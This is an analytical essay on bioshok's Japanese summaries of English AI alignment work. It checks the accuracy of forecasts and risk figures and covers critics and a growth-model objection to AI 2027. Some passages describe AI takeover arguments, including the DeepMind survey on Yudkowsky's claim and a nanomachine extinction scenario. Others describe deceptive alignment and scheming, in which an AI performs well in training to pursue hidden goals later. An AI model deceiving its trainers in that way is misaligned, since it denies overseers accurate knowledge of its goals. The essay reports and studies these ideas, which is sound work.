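# bioshok's Japanese summaries and translations of English-language AI alignment and safety work

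## Who is bioshok, and why relay AI safety work into Japanese?

bioshok is the pseudonym of a commentator who writes in Japanese about AI alignment, the research that aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and about the long-term dangers of highly capable AI. Most of this writing appears on the social network X, under the handle @bioshok3, and most of it relays English-language research papers, forum posts and essays to Japanese readers. The longest work is a guide of about 150 pages from January 2024.

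bioshok's public self-description is one sentence in a profile on LessWrong, an English-language forum. It mentions regular tweets in Japanese about AI alignment and "the long-term risks of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do). The profile doesn't include a name, employer or training.

### Works and dates

Apart from the X posts and the guide, bioshok has written a few questions and comments in English on LessWrong. Searches of note.com, a Japanese blogging platform, by name and by topic turned up no article by bioshok. The main items, in rough order of date:

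- Late 2022: an early X post, which survives on a wiki page of notes about AGI, *汎用人工知能* (Japanese for "artificial general intelligence"). bioshok links to a piece by the alignment team at the AI company DeepMind and tells Japanese readers that eight researchers there had responded, around August, to arguments that AGI endangers humanity. According to the post, all eight more or less agreed with the argument that a misaligned superintelligence could easily take over. bioshok's verdict is "yabasugiru", slang for something like "way too scary".
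- 2023: further X posts on experts' forecasts. bioshok later used the account as a store of references, and the guide links to three of these posts for the AGI forecasts of Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman and Shane Legg.
- 30 January 2024: the guide, *AIのもたらす深刻なリスクとその歴史的背景* (2024), whose title means "The severe risks posed by AI and their historical background". From here on it is simply the 2024 guide.
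- Undated: two English questions on LessWrong. In one, bioshok asks when people began to use the term "AI alignment". The guide has a section on the history and translation of that term, so the question probably came first. The other concerns deceptive alignment, the case in which an AI behaves as wanted during training while holding a different goal.
- April 2025 or later: bioshok3's longest English comment, which questions the pace of technological progress in the AI 2027 scenario. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit, released that month-by-month forecast in April 2025, according to the blog summary *The AI 2027 Report*.
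- 1 January 2026: the Japanese non-profit AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) opened a new chapter, as its chairperson Yamakawa (2026), in *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"*, announced. Its council list includes bioshok.

### The ideas involved

In the guide, bioshok defines AI alignment as research on getting AI to do what humans want. bioshok expects some Japanese readers to know the term from a 2022 OpenAI paper on tuning language models with human feedback, and so to associate it with chatbots that avoid biased remarks. That counts as alignment too, but the field grew out of concern about how to deal safely with AI more capable than people. Alignment is also narrower than AI safety, which also covers, for example, the safety of self-driving cars.

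The guide's question-and-answer pages illustrate the difficulty with an example in which someone orders a powerful AI to eradicate cancer, and it eradicates the people who get cancer. bioshok says that even a very clever AI might understand what the person meant and still pursue something else. Similarly, people can learn that they like artificial flavours because evolution pushed their ancestors towards nutritious food, but learning this doesn't make them crave nutritious food.

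There is less agreement about whose intentions count. Koichi Takahashi, a researcher at Keio University and the RIKEN institute who chairs ALIGN, quoted two definitions in his talk of 30 June 2024, *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (Takahashi, 2024). The first, from a report by Britain's science ministry, refers to the values and intentions of the AI's developer. The second, by the researcher Tan Zhi Xuan, refers to systems that robustly act "in our collective interests". An AI that faithfully served its developer while harming everyone else would meet the first definition but not the second. bioshok treats the choice of values as a separate debate that will need ordinary citizens as well as experts from many fields.

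As a rough test for AGI, bioshok asks whether a system could do the job of a scientist, a chief executive or a novelist. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The guide describes several ways an AGI might become superintelligent. Computers run faster than brains, so even an AI of human ability might do in minutes what takes a person days. It might also think better than people do, which bioshok illustrates with the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who beat a team of thousands of players, including other grandmasters. An AI could also make as many copies of itself as the hardware allowed and have them work together.

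Existential risk is the reason all this worries people. bioshok uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition, which covers threats that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. Extinction is the clearest case, but a collapse from which civilisation never recovers would also qualify, and a lasting authoritarian dystopia might. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people and left humanity able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

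Much of the debate about AI safety takes place on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a linked site for technical alignment research. Researchers and amateurs post essays there and argue about them in the comments, and much alignment work appears there first. The DeepMind piece in bioshok's 2022 post is on the Alignment Forum, as is the essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, that sets out the case for AGI ruin. A Japanese reader who wanted to follow the field therefore had to read long English posts, often written for people who had read the earlier ones.

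### What existed in Japanese

bioshok gives the reason for the guide in its opening pages. During 2023 the risk of human extinction from AI had moved into ordinary politics. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In November 28 countries and the EU, Japan's allies and China among them, signed the Bletchley Declaration on serious AI risks. "Generative AI" was a buzzword in Japan that same year, and bioshok feared that readers would put the talk of extinction down to fashion, when the debate was in fact more than twenty years old. Yet almost nothing in Japanese covered the background, the arguments and the countermeasures together. bioshok wrote the guide as a reference to fill that hole.

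The claim covers only comprehensive treatments and is qualified with "almost". The guide's reading list supports it, since nearly every entry is in English. The exceptions include a Japanese article on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and the website of its local branch, Effective Altruism Japan. The list also has Robert Miles's English videos on AI safety, most of which the Japanese group had subtitled. Of the seven books, only Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* has a link to a Japanese edition. bioshok was looking for Japanese material and could recommend very little, so a casual reader is unlikely to have found more.

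Others had noticed the same lack. In 2023 Shoka Kadoi, a Japanese LessWrong user, posted *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan?* on the forum in English and Japanese. Readers disagreed about whether this was worth doing. One saw rapid progress in the United States but little in Japan, and asked whether enough people in Japan were working towards AGI to justify a special effort. Another agreed that bridging each culture gap takes a lot of work, and wanted an estimate of the benefit for Japanese, Russian or Chinese before anyone was sent to do it. A third thought Japanese academics might be less "allergic" to alignment than Western ones, in which case the ideas could get a better reception on returning to America.

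Among those who favoured the effort, one reader recommended two introductory posts, said that the first needed translating, and hoped for more conversations in Japanese. The same reader suggested that Japanese AI scientists should introduce the subject to their colleagues, and mentioned a worry then current in Britain and America: publicity might tempt more people to race to build AI. (This reader spoke no Japanese and had ChatGPT translate the whole reply.)

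A lawyer who had lived in Tokyo for twelve years thought the abstract style of argument was a bigger problem in Japan than language, which machine translation was making less and less relevant. The lawyer expected arguments that go from a small probability of one very specific disaster to a demand for urgent prevention to fail there, and arguments that go from a high probability of social disruption to a demand for more information to be better received. The lawyer offered this as a hunch, backed it with a comparison of European and Japanese AI regulation, and admitted that it needed much more support.

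The wiki page *汎用人工知能*, which preserves bioshok's 2022 post, also has passages from Yudkowsky's essay translated into Japanese by the program DeepL, and they illustrate the point about machine translation. Yudkowsky writes that anyone who got as far as an AI "less than roughly certain to kill everybody" could probably reduce the danger much further with slightly more effort. DeepL's version starts instead from an AI with almost no chance of killing everyone, which is close to the opposite. It also omits Yudkowsky's remark that any survivors at all would mean alignment had succeeded, and it translates "unaligned" as *seiretsu shite inai*, a phrase for people or objects that are not standing in line. A Japanese reader of that page would have badly misunderstood what Yudkowsky thought. Translation programs have improved a great deal since, but in 2022 and 2023 a human intermediary who knew the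 field was still useful.

Takahashi's slides trace Japan's discussion of AI policy back to academic meetings on AI and society in 2015, followed by draft government guidelines for AI research in 2017, "human-centric" principles in 2019 and the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023. This discussion focused mainly on immediate problems such as bias, copyright, privacy and fake news. Long-term risks had received "relatively little attention", and Japanese researchers had only a minor presence in alignment. Takahashi called this a missed opportunity for Japan, which is the only Asian country in the G7 and has many researchers.

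Yusuke Hayashi, a director of ALIGN, offers one explanation for why alignment gets so little attention in Japan. In *AIアライメントの新たな地平* ("New horizons in AI alignment"), Hayashi (2025) argues that only the companies and governments trying to build AGI seriously consider alignment, and those are in San Francisco or between Beijing and Shanghai. Japan lacks the capacity to build AGI, so it focuses on domestic governance and on gathering information from the United States about the best language models and about alignment. If Hayashi is right, bioshok's work on X is a private version of the information-gathering that Japan does as a country. Okamoto, in *法律学としての AI アライメント* ("AI alignment as legal science"), writes that Japanese legal scholarship had not previously treated alignment as part of its subject either.

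All of these people wanted more attention for alignment, and none of them had counted the Japanese texts. But their accounts agree, and the timing of an introductory alignment course supports them. ALIGN planned to launch the course, which Takahashi billed as the first ever in Japanese, on 10 July 2024, more than five months after bioshok finished the guide.

### New organisations since 2024

Japan set up an AI Safety Institute in 2024, the third in the world by Takahashi's count. Takahashi's slides list September 2024 as ALIGN's start, but the talk took place in June, when the network already had about 100 active members on Slack and was running webinars and study groups. ALIGN may have planned its formal founding for September.

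Kadoi returned to the LessWrong question nearly a year and a half after asking it, the day after a symposium to celebrate ALIGN's establishment. By then there was also an AI Governance Association, and Kadoi saw the three bodies as representing government, academia and industry. All three had said at the symposium that they wanted to work together. More important for someone in bioshok's position, ALIGN's members were discussing alignment, including existential risk, mainly in Japanese. That could not be taken for granted even in Tokyo, where AI Safety東京 holds its monthly meetings in English and, on its page *勉強会しませんか* ("Won't you join our study group?"), refers people who want Japanese sessions to ALIGN.

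More introductory texts have appeared as well. *The ABCs of AI Alignment* (2025), a Japanese beginner's guide from that April, explains the subject with the help of a talking rabbit. It is much lighter than bioshok's 150 pages, but it gave newcomers an easy place to start, so bioshok's remark about the lack of Japanese material is best read as a description of January 2024.

The new groups also ask their own question, which is how humans and AIs can live together. Kadoi, who mentions Japan's animist and polytheist traditions and its science-fiction animation, asks how AGI and humanity can "coexist and co-prosper". Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, published a manifesto in June 2025 arguing that humanity's most promising route to a lasting future is for humans and AIs to live in symbiosis and protect each other's well-being. The 2024 guide starts with the earlier and less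 hopeful question of whether people will be able to give such AIs the goals they intend at all.

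## How faithful are the summaries, and how are they framed?

Most of the figures bioshok passes on look right, but bioshok tends to leave out details such as the date by which a forecast applies, the exact event it describes or the forecasters' reservations. These omissions usually make the danger look somewhat closer or more certain than it did in English, although a few have the opposite effect.

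### The DeepMind post and the nanomachines

The X post from late 2022, preserved on the wiki page *汎用人工知能*, is the easiest to compare with its source because it has only one. In that source, *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, eight members of the team rated the 43 arguments in Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* on a scale from agree to disagree. bioshok picked out argument 2, that a sufficiently intelligent system with even a moderately good channel for influencing the world would have little trouble gaining overwhelming power and wouldn't need human infrastructure to do it.

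According to bioshok, all eight more or less agreed with argument 2. The DeepMind post lists it among the nine arguments with the most agreement. The post includes three comments on the argument, two starting with "Agree" and one with "Mostly agree", while the ratings are in a separate table. All three comments support bioshok's account, and the team's own summary makes it likely that most of the other answers do too.

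The comments are more guarded than bioshok's post, though. One researcher who agreed remarked that the words "sufficiently high" were "doing a lot of the work here". The argument is about a system clever enough to win, so a person can accept it and still doubt that anyone will build such a system soon, or that it would be misaligned. The researcher who mostly agreed said the answer depended on how the AI could communicate and how carefully people monitored it. This researcher thought an AI that could only send text might still take over if its developers weren't very careful and it advised a lot of people who tended to defer to it.

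bioshok's illustration was much more dramatic. A superintelligence gets people to make a certain DNA sequence, and timed nanomachines that grow from it kill everyone in the world within seconds. Nothing like this is in the DeepMind summary of argument 2. The keeper of the wiki page wondered whether it came from *AGI Ruin*. That is probably right, because the researcher who mostly agreed also expressed doubts about "the mechanism of takeover intended by Yudkowsky", so the original argument must have come with one. If the mechanism was the nanomachines, bioshok illustrated the team's agreement with a detail that one of its members probably disagreed with.

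The team also noticed that people often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how serious its implications were, and it wished it had collected two separate ratings. bioshok's alarmed verdict omits this distinction. The DeepMind post lists sixteen arguments as controversial within the team and four that met with the most disagreement. Those four include the claims that humanity has no plan and that someone must carry out a "pivotal act", a decisive step that stops everyone else from building a dangerous AGI. Someone who read only the X post could easily conclude that DeepMind's safety researchers shared Yudkowsky's outlook.

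Japanese posts on X have traditionally been limited to 140 characters, so bioshok couldn't have included all this, and the link at the top does at least name the alignment team. But the team was calmer than bioshok. The researcher who ran the survey guessed in a later comment that the balance of opinion still held or had shifted a little towards disagreement. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there was no particularly compelling argument that AI systems will end up with catastrophic goals by default. Shah finds the possibility plausible enough to justify a lot of work on preventing it. Wiblin said most people in AI safety are more pessimistic than Shah.

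### When might AGI arrive?

The 2024 guide has far more figures to check. One of the most important is the year by which AI researchers see a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. bioshok correctly reports that this date moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by AI Impacts, a research group. bioshok also treats HLMI as roughly equivalent to AGI, which is a bit loose. HLMI has to be better and cheaper at physical work too, so AGI should, if anything, come earlier.

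bioshok's discussion of forecasts leaves out a much later date from the same survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In the survey, 774 participants answered a question about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone chose to use them. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, about 70 years later than for HLMI.

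Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to take over every occupation at about the same time. The survey's organisers called the gap between the two forecasts surprising and discussed it as a framing effect, in which people's answers depend on how a question is worded. The guide gives only 2047, so its readers don't learn that the researchers gave a date seven decades later when asked nearly the same question.

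The later date wouldn't have undermined bioshok's main point that forecasts were getting shorter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the previous survey put full automation at 2164, so this forecast moved 48 years earlier, while the one for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. bioshok also includes late dates elsewhere. The guide covers Epoch's review of AGI forecasts (Epoch is a group that studies trends in machine learning). Forecasts based on explicit models gave a 50% chance by 2089, and those based on people's judgement gave the same chance by 2045. bioshok notes that the two approaches gave 8% and 25% for 2030, and argues that nobody can ignore risks with numbers like that. This is a reasonable use of the review, and readers can still see the 2089 date.

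In one case, bioshok's guide omits a word, which makes it less alarming than its source. It cites the forecasting site Metaculus for an interval of about ten months between AGI and superintelligence. The Metaculus question measures from "weak" AGI, a lower standard, so the forecasters were predicting an even bigger jump in those ten months.

All these numbers are now about three years old, and 2047 is best read as what researchers thought in October 2023. More recent forecasts tend to give earlier dates. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. That is one blogger's view, and it defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, an easier target than HLMI. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, also seems to expect faster change than before. In the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, someone who had just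 spoken to Christiano reported that Christiano now saw only a 40% chance of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. bioshok was right to tell readers in January 2024 that the forecasts were moving.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

The guide collects several estimates of the risk from AI, and they don't all measure the same thing. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% for an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, and about 5 to 10% from a paper by Joseph Carlsmith. bioshok keeps an important assumption of Carlsmith's analysis, that the AI systems make plans and pursue long-term goals, but gives no time limit for the estimate. A 10% risk by the middle of the century would be far more pressing than the same risk over all future time, and a Japanese reader can't tell which of these Carlsmith's estimate is closer to, or how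 it compares with Ord's.

bioshok's account of Christiano's estimates has a different problem. bioshok writes that Christiano sees a 20% chance that most humans die and a 26% chance of an undesirable future in which most of them are alive. The 20% is on Christiano's list, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces, but the 26% isn't. It comes from subtracting the 20% from Christiano's 46% for humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future".

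The subtraction works. Christiano's 46% is made up of:

- 22% for an AI takeover, with most humans dying in half of these cases (11%)
- 9% for deaths on the same scale without a takeover, for instance in a more destructive war
- 15% for other permanent failures, such as a lasting dystopia

Most humans die in 20% of cases (11% plus 9%). The 26% combines the other half of the takeovers with the other failures. The calculation is correct, whether bioshok or someone else did it first, but the guide presents the result as Christiano's own estimate.

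The guide's omissions are more serious. It leaves out that both of Christiano's figures cover the ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and that almost half of the 20% has nothing to do with AI taking over. Because the passage is about uncontrollable AI, readers will assume that the AI does all the killing. On the other hand, "undesirable" is too mild for Christiano's "irreversibly", since people can recover from an undesirable situation.

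For Yudkowsky, bioshok gives a quotation from a podcast instead of a percentage. In the Japanese version, Yudkowsky says that the chance of creating a safe operating system is effectively zero, and that the situation looks the same for AI alignment. The guide doesn't explain how operating systems are relevant. The quotation reads like the second half of a comparison with computer security, and without the first half a reader could take it for a remark about the software that AI runs on. It also appears among several probabilities of extinction, although it isn't one.

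Opinions still range as widely as when bioshok described them. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since published a book arguing that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will almost certainly die. The reply *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* puts the odds of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6%.

### Smaller claims

To show how far alignment lags behind, bioshok writes that only about 400 of some 100,000 AI researchers work on alignment, linking to Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 forum post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. bioshok doesn't say who counts as an alignment researcher, and including students or part-timers could noticeably change such a small total. *AI Alignment for the Layman* repeats another forum estimate, of about 600 people in technical AI safety, which is a wider field. Both figures are imprecise, but they suggest that the field is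 tiny, which is enough to support bioshok's point. A search found no thread or article by bioshok about *Situational Awareness*, the June 2024 essay that made Aschenbrenner much better known.

The guide makes at least one plain mistake. It says that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, testified at the White House in July 2023 that AI could be open to misuse for large-scale destruction within two or three years. The Senate Judiciary Committee held the hearing, and the guide's own link leads to the committee. The mistake doesn't affect the warning, but it suggests that bioshok was working fast. bioshok can read very closely when something seems wrong, as in a LessWrong comment on a single footnote in a paper by the research group Forethought.

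### Urgency

bioshok thinks the risk is serious and wants readers to feel that there isn't much time. Three times, in nearly the same words, the guide compares humanity's situation to a game of running through a minefield as fast as possible. The image comes with a link to an English essay on "racing through a minefield". The reasoning behind it is that a worldwide halt to AI development isn't realistic, so careful developers have to hurry to stay ahead of careless ones.

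This describes the dilemma well if a halt is unrealistic, but the guide's overview asserts that it is without arguing for it. In the DeepMind post that bioshok had shared a year earlier, the team listed Yudkowsky's argument 4, that the world can't just decide not to build AGI, among the controversial ones. Of the four researchers whose comments appear, three answered "unclear" and one mostly disagreed. One of the four thought that cooperation between Western AI labs was feasible and might buy enough time. Someone who read only the overview would miss this debate. bioshok gets to it only much later, in a passage on OpenAI, mentioning that people have proposed several kinds of pause and that others think a pause would backfire.

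Some of the other rhetoric is dramatic too. bioshok writes that uncontrollable AI might wipe out humanity, which even nuclear war seems unlikely to do, and that even Mars may not be safe. A better passage compares AI with cars. The modern seat belt arrived in 1951, 43 years after the Model T Ford, and petrol contained lead for decades. Societies usually introduce a technology first and fix its problems afterwards, but bioshok worries that an early failure to control advanced AI might leave nobody able to fix it.

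However, bioshok stresses in the overview that not all experts accept that AI could pose an existential risk in the near future. The case for acting now is also more modest than the minefield suggests. Technical and political problems can take decades to solve, so bioshok thinks it is reasonable to start even if advanced AI is decades away and a catastrophe isn't very likely. Most of the errors in the figures would not undermine this argument.

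The guide also includes a chart of 800 survey responses, with one bar per researcher, in which most people gave some probability to both a wonderful outcome and one as bad as extinction. Just after giving Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10%, bioshok notes that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the existential risk small enough to ignore. bioshok says opinions on the risk range from almost impossible to almost certain, which was true.

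### The critics

The guide has a chapter on criticism. Going by its table of contents, objections to the idea of existential risk from AI get one page, criticism of longtermism gets three, and replies from effective altruists get seven. (Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time.)

The single page is fair but very compressed. It takes three premises of the case for AI risk and gives an objection to each:

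- Superhuman AI will pursue goals. It might instead behave like someone trying to make money for Walmart, without any wish to reshape the world, and most demand may be for systems that just turn an input into an output.
- Those goals will be bad. AI may learn values closer to human ones than the pessimists expect.
- Superhuman AI will overpower humanity. The gap in ability may not be so large, and the world's problems may be hard for AI too.

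bioshok doesn't try to rebut any of these. A list of further criticism follows, which includes an argument that deceptive alignment is very unlikely and several attacks on Yudkowsky's comparison between AI training and evolution. One item, a case for optimism about alignment, has the words "I don't endorse this" in its link. bioshok doesn't pass on the warning.

Here bioshok presents LeCun's argument, made with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, that fear of a Terminator scenario distracts from real dangers such as AI weapons and economic disruption. LeCun has also said that developers won't give AI a drive for power and that it won't develop one naturally. bioshok concludes that LeCun must think alignment is fairly easy, and for LeCun's assumptions refers readers to an analysis by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. LeCun's own explanation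 would have been a better source.

The longest criticism comes from the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. They coined the term "TESCREAL" for a group of movements ranging from transhumanism to longtermism, which they accuse of eugenic thinking, an unhealthy culture and a willingness to justify terrible acts for the sake of the far future. bioshok finds the evidence of eugenic thinking thin. bioshok also doubts that effective altruism as a whole has an unhealthy culture, but admits to not knowing the details.

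bioshok takes the third charge more seriously and checks it against two of Nick Bostrom's papers. The 2002 paper does mention an incentive for pre-emptive strikes between states in a nanotechnology arms race, but bioshok considers this analysis and not a recommendation. The 2019 paper is harder to dismiss. It discusses constant surveillance of everyone as a way to stop individuals from using some future weapon of mass destruction. bioshok notes that Bostrom recognises the danger of tyranny and would start with narrower controls, but also quotes the conclusion, where Bostrom suggests that much stronger policing and global governance may be the only general solution. This gives Torres part of the point, and it is the most even-handed reading in the chapter.

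The rest is mostly replies. bioshok cites grant data showing that Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's biggest funder, had spent more on global health than on AI risk, so the movement can't be only about the far future. bioshok then quotes at length from a defence of longtermism, while disclaiming any expertise in philosophy, and keeps the defender's admissions that longtermism might be easier to abuse than other ideologies and that nobody has settled the question.

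The guide presents the case for taking AI risk seriously. bioshok accepts most of that case but is open about the opposition to it. The guide's bias is mainly in how much bioshok explains each side. bioshok explains the arguments for the risk in Japanese over dozens of pages, but gives most of the arguments against it only a line and a link. Apart from one Japanese blog post, those links lead to English texts, which many of the guide's readers were relying on bioshok to read for them.

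## Does bioshok question the sources, and how far does the work reach?

In a few English posts on LessWrong, bioshok addresses the people who wrote the sources. In most of these posts bioshok asks for an explanation, but in one bioshok raises a serious objection to the arithmetic behind some dramatic forecasts. There is less evidence about bioshok's influence in Japan. At least one reader checked a post against its source, and a group of researchers gave bioshok a seat on a council, but the number of readers is unknown.

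### Questions about words and goals

In one post, bioshok asks when people began to say "AI alignment" and how it differs from "value alignment". bioshok had found a 2018 article by Paul Christiano and guessed that the term began around then, but it is older. A LessWrong post, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, traces it to the phrase "the value alignment problem" in a November 2014 essay by Stuart Russell, though Russell has denied coining the name. Yudkowsky adopted the shorter form in 2015, and Christiano used it in 2016 while still preferring "AI control". The term did become popular around the date bioshok guessed. In 2018, Rohin Shah used it for a newsletter and the Alignment Forum put it in its name.

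Christiano's article helps answer the other half of the question. He wanted a word for the problem of building an AI that tries to do what its operator wants, separate from the problem of understanding what people want.

The second question is about deceptive alignment. bioshok had read that a deceptive model might care about "random proxies" it picked up early in training. A proxy here is something that tended to accompany success, like collecting coins in a game where coins raised the score. bioshok asks whether the AI's final goal would look random to people, such as mass-producing objects of some peculiar shape, or have some recognisable connection with its training. A goal such as power or curiosity would seem connected with almost any task.

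*Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* argues that training has no way to favour sufficiently capable AIs with good goals. Whatever such an AI wants in the long run, it will try to get a high reward in training because that helps it reach its goal later, so all such AIs perform equally well. Joseph Carlsmith makes a related argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). If good performance in training is a good way to gain power, then a very wide variety of goals would give an AI a reason to perform well. He put the chance of this kind of deception at 25%, given ordinary training methods and goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to attempt it.

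These arguments explain why training might not correct a strange goal, but not where the goal came from. An AI presumably gets its first goals while it is still too weak to deceive anyone, and those goals are probably related to what its developers rewarded. As with the 2024 guide's example of artificial flavours, an AI's goal could be easy to explain afterwards and still not be what anyone wanted.

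### How could centuries of progress fit into two years?

bioshok's longest comment is about the speed of technological change. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, predicted that superhuman AI would have a bigger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. As bioshok reads the scenario, AI achieves centuries' worth of technological progress within one or two years, without a very large expansion of industry. bioshok accepts that superintelligence could cause an explosion of technology, but wants to know how much new laboratory equipment and other research capital it would need.

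To make the question precise, bioshok turns to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which argues that AI could probably produce a century of progress in a decade. In its model, research effort drives technology but has diminishing returns, because ideas get harder to find as technology advances and researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. On these assumptions, research effort would have to grow about 600-fold by the end of the decade to produce a century of progress. A ten-million-fold increase would produce more than three centuries of progress.

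Research also needs physical work and equipment, so a footnote divides research effort into cognitive labour (C) and physical inputs (P). It combines them in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function:

Research effort = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The 0.7 comes from American data in which labour accounts for about 70% of research spending. With P fixed, a 600-fold increase in effort requires a bit less than 10,000 times as much cognitive labour. Forethought allows for a 10,000-fold increase and expects AI to supply at least ten billion times as much, which seems to leave an enormous margin.

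bioshok's objection is that the margin depends on the choice of function. Cobb-Douglas has an elasticity of substitution of 1. (This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another.) At 1, each doubling of cognitive labour raises research effort by the same percentage, however little equipment there is. But Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimated the elasticity between research labour and research capital at 0.7 to 0.8, using American data for 1968 to 2019. Below 1, a shortage of equipment eventually stops extra thinking from helping much.

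Here is an illustration with simple numbers, which aren't bioshok's. Suppose that P stays at 1 and C rises from 1 to 1,000. Cobb-Douglas gives 1,000^0.7, or about 126 times the original research effort. With an elasticity of 0.75 and the same weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the formula becomes:

Research effort = (0.7 × C^(−1/3) + 0.3 × P^(−1/3))^(−3)

When C is 1,000, C^(−1/3) is 0.1. The bracket is then 0.07 + 0.3 = 0.37, and research effort is about 20 times the original. If C keeps rising, the first term shrinks towards zero and research effort approaches a limit of 1/0.3³, or about 37 times the original. That is far below the 600 needed for a century of progress in a decade. If bioshok is right about the elasticity, the example shows that Forethought's huge surplus of cognitive labour is not enough by itself. It is not a forecast of what AI will do, because equipment won't stay fixed.

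bioshok takes a ten-billion-fold increase in cognitive labour and calculates how much research capital would have to grow:

| Elasticity | 100 years of progress | 300 years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | not given | about 3 times |
| 0.75 | about 17 times | several hundred thousand times |
| 0.7 | about 45 times | about 650,000 times |

Most of this is easy to reproduce from the formula and Forethought's thresholds. At 0.75 the answers are about 17 and 340,000, and at 0.7 they are about 37 and 650,000. With an elasticity of 1, capital needn't grow at all. The small differences don't affect the argument. bioshok also says the several-hundred-thousand-fold expansion equals hundreds of times current world GDP. This is harder to follow, because it implies that all of today's research capital is worth about a thousandth of a year's world output, which seems much too low.

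### How strong is the objection?

This objection is stronger against *AI 2027* than against Forethought. To grow 17-fold in ten years, capital would have to grow by about 33% a year, roughly ten times as fast as American research capital grew between 1968 and 2019, according to Growiec and colleagues. But Forethought also expects an "industrial explosion" in which robots build factories and more robots, and output doubles every few years or even months. If capital doubled every two and a half years, that would be enough. To grow as much in two years, it would have to double about every six months from the start.

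This is a problem because Forethought's *The industrial explosion* argues that physical automation will probably begin after the automation of cognitive work and proceed more slowly. It adds that human workers directed by AI might raise physical output tenfold within a few years, even before robots take over. bioshok concludes that one or two years might bring only about 100 years of progress. Even that looks too high, because the 600-fold threshold is for progress spread over ten years, and compressing it into two would take more effort as work is duplicated.

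Forethought anticipated the general worry about equipment. It replies that fields such as mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while others waited, that simulations and old data could replace some experiments, and that AIs could spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the most useful ones. These points are reasonable, and the first doesn't depend on the elasticity for research as a whole, but they don't justify using an elasticity of 1 in the footnote.

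The estimate of 0.7 to 0.8 has its own weaknesses as a guide to superintelligence. From 1968 to 2019, capital per researcher only about doubled. bioshok applies the result to a world where cognitive labour outgrows capital by a factor of many millions, so capital per researcher would fall, and by a vastly larger factor. The categories also match poorly. Growiec and colleagues count researchers' computers as capital, while Forethought counts the work of AI researchers, who would run on computers, as labour. Forethought also includes physical labour in its physical inputs.

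There may be some double counting too. Growiec and colleagues conclude that research capital has become scarce, and they offer this as an alternative to the view that ideas are getting harder to find. bioshok quotes this conclusion, but the figures in the table match thresholds that Forethought calculated by assuming that ideas are getting harder to find. Someone who accepts the new elasticity should probably weaken that assumption, which would lower the thresholds and the amount of capital needed.

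Other economists' work supports bioshok's general point. *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth*, a US Census Bureau working paper, attributes at least 77% of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s to inputs other than labour. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a very preliminary draft, that "weak links" in the economy restrain explosive growth. Forecasts for the whole economy also depend heavily on the choice of elasticity. *Comment on Barnett 2025* describes an estimate in which a thousandfold increase in remote workers raises output 300-fold if the elasticity is 10, but only 1.5- to 3-fold if it is 0.5.

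bioshok ends with three questions for the *AI 2027* team. Does the scenario assume an elasticity of about 1? If the true figure is 0.75, how would the scenario change, given that mind uploading and atomically precise manufacturing might then be out of reach? And could a superintelligence raise the elasticity itself, by getting more information out of the same equipment or replacing experiments with simulations?

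The last question combines two effects. Simulations that replace experiments would make thinking a better substitute for equipment. An AI that got 17 times as much out of existing laboratories would in effect have 17 times the capital, without changing the elasticity. That gain may be the best hope for the faster scenario, but nobody knows how large it would be. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, almost nobody is trying to estimate how long AIs of a given ability would take to develop particular technologies, or what resources they would need. No reply to bioshok from the *AI 2027* team or Forethought has been found.

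In the comment, bioshok takes one assumption, finds a published estimate that contradicts it and calculates the consequences. This is much closer scrutiny than bioshok gives most forecasts when writing for Japanese readers. The result makes the future look less dramatic, so bioshok doesn't only look for reasons to be alarmed.

### Who reads bioshok?

Most of bioshok's audience is presumably on X, but no dated count of followers or views shows how large it is. The best evidence of an individual reader is the wiki page *汎用人工知能*, whose keeper saved the post about DeepMind and compared it with the English original, so at least this reader used bioshok's post as a way into the English debate rather than a substitute for it.

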